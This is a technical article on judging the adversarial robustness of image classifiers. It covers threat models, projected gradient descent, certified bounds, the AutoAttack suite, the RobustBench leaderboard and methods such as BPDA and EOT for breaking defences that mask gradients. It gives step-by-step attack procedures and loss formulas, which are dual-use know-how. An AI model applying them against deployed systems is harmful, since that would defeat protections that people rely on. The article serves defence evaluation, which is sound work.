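# Judging whether a defence is adversarially robust: attack suites, adaptive attacks and certificates

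## What a robustness claim says, and what attacks and proofs can show

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, within set limits, so that the model gets it wrong. A *defence* is any change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers worked out how to test defences using image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers now need those methods most for language models.

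Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, assign it to a class they chose. The changes were too faint to see, and AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures they printed "ostrich".

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed every value in the image by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction raised the network's error. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

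Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as many small changes adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No value moves by more than ε, but the total change grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Random noise does not line up with the weights and does far less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

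### Threat models and robust accuracy

A robustness claim has no definite meaning without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change, know and aim for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial experiment would.

The attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The threat model limits how much the attacker may change the input by specifying a distance measure, usually a *norm*, and a *perturbation budget* ε, the largest distance allowed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the three common choices of norm. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The panda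 attack had an L∞ budget of 0.007.

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Evaluators normally assume the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system must stay secure even when everything about how it works is public except a replaceable key. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands the black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

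The threat model also limits which attacks can refute a robustness claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of at most 1.5, an adversarial example at distance 3 may be a useful finding but does not refute the claim. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a small norm, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are highly limited. They justify using them by arguing that a model that fails even under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

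With a threat model in place, robustness becomes a precise statement. A classifier f is robust at an input x with true label y when

f(x′) = y for every valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines it in this form, where "valid" means that x′ is still a possible image. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that f classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs at which the whole statement holds. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may submit x unmodified.

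The claim covers every allowed x′, so a single x′ with the wrong label refutes it for that x, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. Failed attempts do not prove the claim unless they cover all the possibilities, and there are too many to check. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. If each can stay the same, rise by one grey level or fall by one, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, roughly 10³⁷⁴. Random sampling does not help much. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. An attacker therefore needs some way to guide the search.

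### Projected gradient descent

The usual search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, in the form set out by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss function L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The panda attack takes a single step of full size in that direction:

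x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

PGD takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

For an L∞ budget the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point x₀ within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and keep only its sign for each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of that sign.
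4. Apply the projection Proj: wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit, and bring any impossible pixel value back into the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, from a hundred to several thousand times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong label. If it does not, start again from another random point.

The step and the projection take different forms under other norms. Many later attacks keep this loop but replace one part, most often the loss function or the way the attacker obtains the gradient.

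The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, so PGD can stop at a low one and miss a higher one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" adversary of that kind, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture was too optimistic as a guide to evaluation. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes a different attack, tested on a classifier of handwritten digits that had been defended by training on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The attack gave a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below the figure from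 PGD.

### Bounds from above and from below

When an attack fails on an input, the input may be robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. The share of test inputs that survive an attack is therefore an *upper bound* on true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower this bound but not raise it.

A *certificate* works from the other side. It is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer, and the program that looks for such proofs is a *verifier*. When a verifier finds no proof, the input may still be robust. So the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists, the *certified accuracy*, is a *lower bound*:

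certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose 55% of 1,000 test images survive the best attack anyone has tried, and a verifier certifies 30%. Then 450 images are certainly not robust, 300 certainly are, and nobody knows about the other 250. The robust accuracy is therefore from 30% to 55%, and a paper that reports only the 55% gives only an upper bound.

For small networks, we can find the true value and see how far off both bounds were. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists. They ran it on classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For four networks of the same design, each trained for its own L∞ budget, they got a definite answer for every test image.

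| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Survived PGD | True robust accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 37.5% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, either bound would have been adequate. At the largest, PGD failed to find an existing adversarial example for almost one image in ten, and the earlier certificates did not cover more than a quarter of the images that were robust.

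On larger networks, the upper and lower bounds often do not meet. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a faster verifier and tested it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With an L∞ budget of 2/255, the classifier was still correct under PGD on 65.0% of 200 test images, and the new verifier certified 46.5%. Three other verifiers had certified 21.5%, 32.8% and 38.0% on the same network. Certified accuracy thus depends on the strength of the verifier as well as on the network, much as accuracy under attack depends on the attacker. The bounds sometimes meet, as they did at 24.8% for another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper.

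Many defences come with no certificate, so the case for them rests on attacks that failed, and the reliability of those attacks matters more. *Beta-CROWN* describes verifiers of its type as limited to relatively small models, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even a valid certificate does not yet amount to security.

### Defences that later attacks broke

That case has often failed. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. They defeated all ten, though two made attacks harder on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker took no account of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the classifier and detector together, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

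The next year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without certificates. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that their design spoiled the gradient that an attack like PGD follows, so the attack failed even though adversarial examples existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to 9% or less, and broke the seventh partially. One of the other two defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with what they had claimed.

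Carelessness may explain some of these failures, since few authors in 2017 had tried an *adaptive attack*, one designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected, using only already well-known techniques. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, hundreds of defences have been proposed, and the claims of "only a handful" have held up.

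In most of these cases, the published accuracy was correct for the attack used. The mistake was to treat it as the robust accuracy, when it was only an upper bound from a weak attack.

### A standard test or an expert's attention

Researchers have drawn two lessons from this record. One is that authors should not choose and tune the attacks on their own defences, and that evaluation should be a standard test that gives the same result whoever runs it. The leading example is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) repeats its makers' description of it as "user-independent" and notes that RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defences, uses it as its standard tool. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's makers re-evaluated more than fifty defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than published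 in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

Automated testing can also go beyond a fixed set of attacks, because a program that can check whether an attack has worked can try many and keep the best. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test whether AI agents could break published defences unaided. Among agents built on models from early 2025, the best broke 21% of the real defences.

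The other lesson is that each defence needs an expert's attention. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of their targets, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Newer defences give this view some support. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses classifiers with extra "dummy" output classes. A standard attack such as AutoAttack counts pushing the image into a dummy class as a success, but this does not harm the defended system, so the evaluation overestimates its robustness. The paper also notes a drawback of relying on experts, which is that every new defence takes a lot of manual effort and insight.

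If a standard test breaks a defence, the claim that it is robust is false, no matter who ran the test. People disagree about what to conclude when the test fails to break the defence, and about how much of the further search for attacks can be automated. The sections below follow the order of an evaluation, from the first run of a standard suite to the wording of the verdict.

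## Running a standard suite of attacks

An evaluation of an image classifier usually starts with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because PGD, as commonly run, often overstated robustness. They attributed this to the fixed step size, the usual loss function, and reliance on one kind of attack.

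### Choosing the step size automatically

Standard PGD keeps the same step size throughout. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps jumping over the best point, and if they are too small, it stays near its starting point. Running it for longer does not help much. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest sizes, which did no better in the end. The best step size also varied between defences, so an author who tries only one size may unknowingly be using a weak attack.

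Auto-PGD, their replacement, needs only the number of steps. It begins with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range for a pixel, and checks its progress at preset checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss;
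- the step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the small later ones improve on the best point. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the early search from changing direction too abruptly.

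Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models, giving each attack the same number of steps. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The gain was small, with average robust accuracy of 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the best single version of PGD. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that nobody has to try six versions. Changing the loss function as well lowered the average to 48.5%.

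### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a *logit*, and the class with the largest logit is the model's answer. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). PGD normally tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, where y is the correct class:

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

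The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. PGD for an L∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would still be usable. But networks usually run in single precision, which has no positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds anything much smaller to zero. A zero gradient gives PGD no sign to follow, so the attack stops moving.

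A defence can cause this without becoming any more robust. If it multiplies all the logits by a large constant, the largest logit stays the largest, so the model gives the same answer to every input. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the *Difference of Logits Ratio*, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. The numerator is the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. The denominator is also a difference between logits, so multiplying every logit by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every logit, doesn't change the DLR. The DLR is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when another class has the largest logit.

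Take four classes with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct.

| | Original logits | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 400, 200, 100, 0 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.831 | 1 |
| Probability of the nearest rival | 0.112 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.185 | 0 |
| Weights on ∇z₁ to ∇z₄ in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.169, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
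| DLR | −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.667 | −(400 − 200)/(400 − 100) = −0.667 |

With the larger logits, the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero, so PGD doesn't change any pixels. The DLR loss has the same value for both versions of the model at every input, so its gradient is also the same.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

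Later evidence supports both changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. It scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest successful changes found by any of the attacks, with 100% for always matching them. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. For L∞ attacks on ImageNet photographs, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the DLR by default.

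### Four attacks that fail in different places

AutoAttack runs four attacks, always with the same settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. For a target class t the loss is −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2).
3. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, aimed at the same nine classes.
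4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular class, take more computation than untargeted ones but find more adversarial examples. On colour photographs, the targeted DLR attack did better than the untargeted version against 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.5 points.

FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, while Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as if it were flat, moves towards that boundary, and repeats. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it can work where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it needs no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a wrong label.

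An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it. Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences show why one attack is not enough. The defences are the level-sets defence, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, a network trained with a substitute for cross-entropy, a network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian (its matrix of gradients), and *k-Winners-Take-All*, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and so makes the output discontinuous. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

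| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Neural level sets | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Substitute training loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

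On the adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly, and it is not always the same one. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack did best. Combining the attacks also helps when they succeed on different images, so accuracy under all four can be lower than under any single attack.

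### The first large test

Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 models from 35 papers without adjusting the suite for any of them. Their introduction reports lower robust accuracy than published in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version that needs slightly more computation. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models. In the worst case, the robust accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier fell from a published 64.25% to zero.

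In the paper's results for 49 deterministic models, the only exception is a difference of 0.03 points. That defence had been tested with 180 restarts of PGD at 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Careful researchers could therefore reach the same figure with attacks they set up themselves, but most had not.

These results show that AutoAttack was better than the evaluations authors had been running, but not how close it came to the true robust accuracy. Certificates allow a partial check. For one MNIST network in the test, a verifier had certified 93.32% of the images as robust, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. For a CIFAR-10 network from the same group, certified accuracy was 32.24% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. On these two networks, AutoAttack can therefore have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.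 But both networks had been trained to make proofs easy, and such networks may also be easier to attack thoroughly.

Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the last word. They proposed it as "the minimal test for any new defense".

### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that grew out of the AutoAttack evaluations. It has separate tables for different datasets and norms, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model. A new entry needs a public paper, and its result is marked as unverified unless the authors share the trained model with the maintainers. Anyone can run the same evaluation on their own model with a single function call.

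*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) excluded three kinds of defence because they often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

- **Classifiers with zero gradients.** A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels gives the same output after a very small change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks then fail, and black-box attacks are usually weaker.
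- **Randomised classifiers.** The same image may get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The noise also makes gradients less reliable. AutoAttack has a variant that averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein used it on three randomised models in the first test and got less than the published figure each time, in one case 26.3% instead of 52.8%. But Tramèr and colleagues had shown that averaging is not always enough.
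- **Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input.** Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of the image before classifying it. Computing a gradient through that search is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually have to write a loss function for the particular defence.

A drawback of the exclusions is that they rule out defences such as randomised smoothing, which breaks the second rule because it adds noise to give certificates. Croce and colleagues accepted this because they preferred a reliable evaluation of fewer defences to one that accepted every defence but might greatly overstate the robustness of some. They said they would lift the exclusions if a reliable standard test for these defences appeared.

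RobustBench gives the same reasoning on its home page: adaptive attacks "cannot be standardized by definition", but a benchmark can mostly do without them if it restricts the models. The accuracy of the standard test therefore depends on a human decision about which defences it suits. AutoAttack automates part of this decision by warning the user when a model appears to break one of the restrictions. It also warns when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. A black-box attack should not find much that the gradient attacks missed, so such a drop is a common sign of gradient masking.

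If a defence is outside the permitted class, the suite can still refute a claim that it is robust, but a high score is weak evidence of robustness. A person has to decide whether a new component puts a defence outside the class, which is not always obvious.

### The leaderboard and its rivals in 2026

In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 and L∞ perturbations listed 98 defended models. The top entry was an adversarially trained network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The list has changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model newer than 2024 in either CIFAR-10 table. An August 2025 copy of RobustBench's records on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows that the code was last changed in March 2025.

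Croce and colleagues promised to adopt a different suite if one consistently beat AutoAttack with a similar amount of compute, and so far they have not switched. Newer tools mostly add to AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* runs a quick screening step before the full attacks, with a median speed-up of about 30 times. On ten RobustBench models, its preliminary score gave a ranking close to AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation of 0.82. It also tests each model under several norms. On the same ten models, the average gap between the single-norm result and the worst case over these norms was 23.5 points, so a high rank in one table may be a poor guide to robustness against other kinds of change.

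AttackBench ranks attacks instead of defences. Auto-PGD came at or near the top for L∞ changes, but no attack scored 100%, which supports running several. Scores also depended heavily on the implementation. For attacks limited by the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the pixels, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version restarted five times by default, while the original ran once, and it reached its computation limit before it could search for smaller changes. An evaluation therefore needs to report the implementation as well as the attack.

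Users also shorten the suite to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40 and tested only a quarter of the images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. That error is small for most purposes, but neighbouring entries near the top sometimes differ by less, so results from a shortened suite should not be ranked alongside results from the full one.

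*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, arguing that the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. Simple detectors recognised AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, and the attack became less effective as image resolution increased. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and attacks that are, like those of Carlini and Wagner, have succeeded. The objection is stronger as a warning about what the score measures. Croce and colleagues themselves write that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use.

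### Scores that suit the suite

Researchers who know which attacks they will face can end up tailoring a defence to those attacks. This can happen unintentionally if they try several designs and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score. RobustBench tries to limit this problem by inviting outside attacks and showing two figures for each model, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has reported. These entries from the CIFAR-10 table show how much the two figures can differ.

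| Entry | AutoAttack | Lowest reported | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 66.58% | 66.56% | AutoAttack plus another targeted attack |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on the network it was built from |
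| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

The extra attack made almost no difference for models trained with ordinary adversarial training. The large gaps appeared in models with an unusual component, even though RobustBench had accepted all of them.

MeanSparse is the most instructive case. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that had already had adversarial training and inserted an extra operation before each activation function. Where an internal value a is close to its average μ over the training set, the operation replaces it with the average:

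output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, otherwise a

Here σ is the standard deviation of the value, and α sets the width of the band. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but are useful to an attacker. The output is constant inside the band, so its gradient is zero there.

Amini and colleagues chose α by trying a range of values and looking for the highest robustness, measured with Auto-PGD, at almost unchanged clean accuracy. On one network, accuracy under attack rose from 73.9% with no band to 74.7% at α = 0.25, then fell to 72.4% at α = 0.5. They considered whether this was overfitting to the test images and found a similar pattern on the training images. That does not rule out overfitting to the attack, because the score can rise whether a wider band removes adversarial examples or just hides more of the gradient from Auto-PGD.

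They acknowledged that the operation masks gradients and ran two further checks on a smaller network. Under Square Attack, accuracy rose from 57.4% without MeanSparse to 60.3% with α = 0.2. But Auto-PGD had brought the original network to 49.1%, so Square Attack was too weak to show whether the improvement was real. They also wrote an adaptive attack that penalised changes the operation would block. With MeanSparse, accuracy was 53.6% under this attack and 53.9% under ordinary PGD, while the original network had 51.6%. As they describe it, the adaptive attack did not replace the missing gradient.

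The attack recorded on RobustBench runs the defended model unchanged but substitutes a usable gradient for the MeanSparse operation when working out the next step. It reduced robust accuracy on the top-ranked network to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same network has under AutoAttack without MeanSparse. On the other network, robust accuracy fell to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain disappeared in both cases. RobustBench marks the entries for k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but not these two.

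The AutoAttack figure is still used. In July 2026 Bunzel called MeanSparse the most robust model in the CIFAR-10 table, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard ranks it second. The top-ranked model has 73.71% in both columns, but the figures may match only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

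## Recognising an attack that has failed

When an attack misses adversarial examples, the usual reason is *gradient masking*, meaning the model's gradient does not lead the attack towards them. An evaluator can look for symptoms of masking, repair the gradient, or try the same attack on a model known to have adversarial examples.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

At each step, a gradient attack runs a forward pass, which computes the model's output layer by layer, and a backward pass, which multiplies the layers' derivatives together from output to input to get the gradient. A single bad derivative can therefore spoil the gradient. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

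*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, each of which is 1 if the value exceeds a particular threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel.

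*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices while classifying. One such defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Each gradient reflects only one set of random choices, so a step that works for that set may not work for the next.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations. For instance, before classifying an image, PixelDefend uses a generative model to make it more typical, which requires evaluating a network many times in a row. If each of a hundred steps halves the gradient, the final gradient is about 10³⁰ times smaller.

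The seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients include all three kinds.

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | 5% |
| Random dropping of neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
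| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a similar method with another generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the operation that shatters the gradients with a similar one that has a useful derivative.

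The simplest case is a defence that cleans up the image with an operation g and then applies an ordinary classifier f. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is roughly that of a function that changes nothing, which is 1. The attacker can therefore use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In words, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original.

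Other operations need their own stand-ins. In thermometer encoding with l levels, the k-th digit jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel value x passes k/l. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which has a slope of 1 above the threshold. The defence had 50% accuracy under its developers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. When combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy under the developers' attack but 30% under BPDA, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

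The stand-in gives only an approximate gradient, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must also use the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

Using a stand-in where none is needed can itself mask the gradient. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called Sabre, whose code applied BPDA unnecessarily. Removing this use of BPDA was enough to break the defence. Sabre also rounded pixel values, a step that did need a stand-in, and adding one raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 100%.

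For stochastic gradients the repair is *Expectation over Transformation*, or EOT. If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker aims to fool the model on average over t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where t₁ to t_k are k random draws. Against the defence that drops neurons at random, ten draws per step were enough. The makers of the resizing defence had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. EOT reduced this to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

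Some attacks must handle both randomness and a missing derivative. Image quilting, for example, rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images in a way that is random and has no derivative. The attack on it averaged gradients over random draws and used a differentiable approximation to compute the gradient for each draw.

For vanishing or exploding gradients, the attacker can sometimes avoid the long computation. Suppose g moves each image towards a set of typical images. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z instead of over pixels. The gradient of f(h(z)) does not pass through g. This would have defeated a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the real one changed even the images it should have left alone. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also defeated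 PixelDefend.

### Symptoms of a failed attack

These repairs help only if the evaluator notices that something is wrong. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues expanded them into a checklist in 2019. Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other.

- **An unlimited attack does not reach 0% accuracy.** With no limit on the changes, the attacker could swap the image for one from another class. If some images survive, the attack is stuck or someone has applied it wrongly. Even an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn every image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
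- **Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.** A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If accuracy ever rises, the attack is flawed, and if it levels off well above zero, the attack is probably not using the extra room. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** This is the sign behind AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack, and it means that the gradient is misleading. The makers of thermometer encoding had this evidence in their own results. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples copied over from another model left 67%.
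- **One step beats many.** An attack with many steps is probably stuck at a low peak of the loss, or its steps are too large.
- **Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack missed.** Adversarial examples are then common near the image, and a working gradient attack should have found them. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images.
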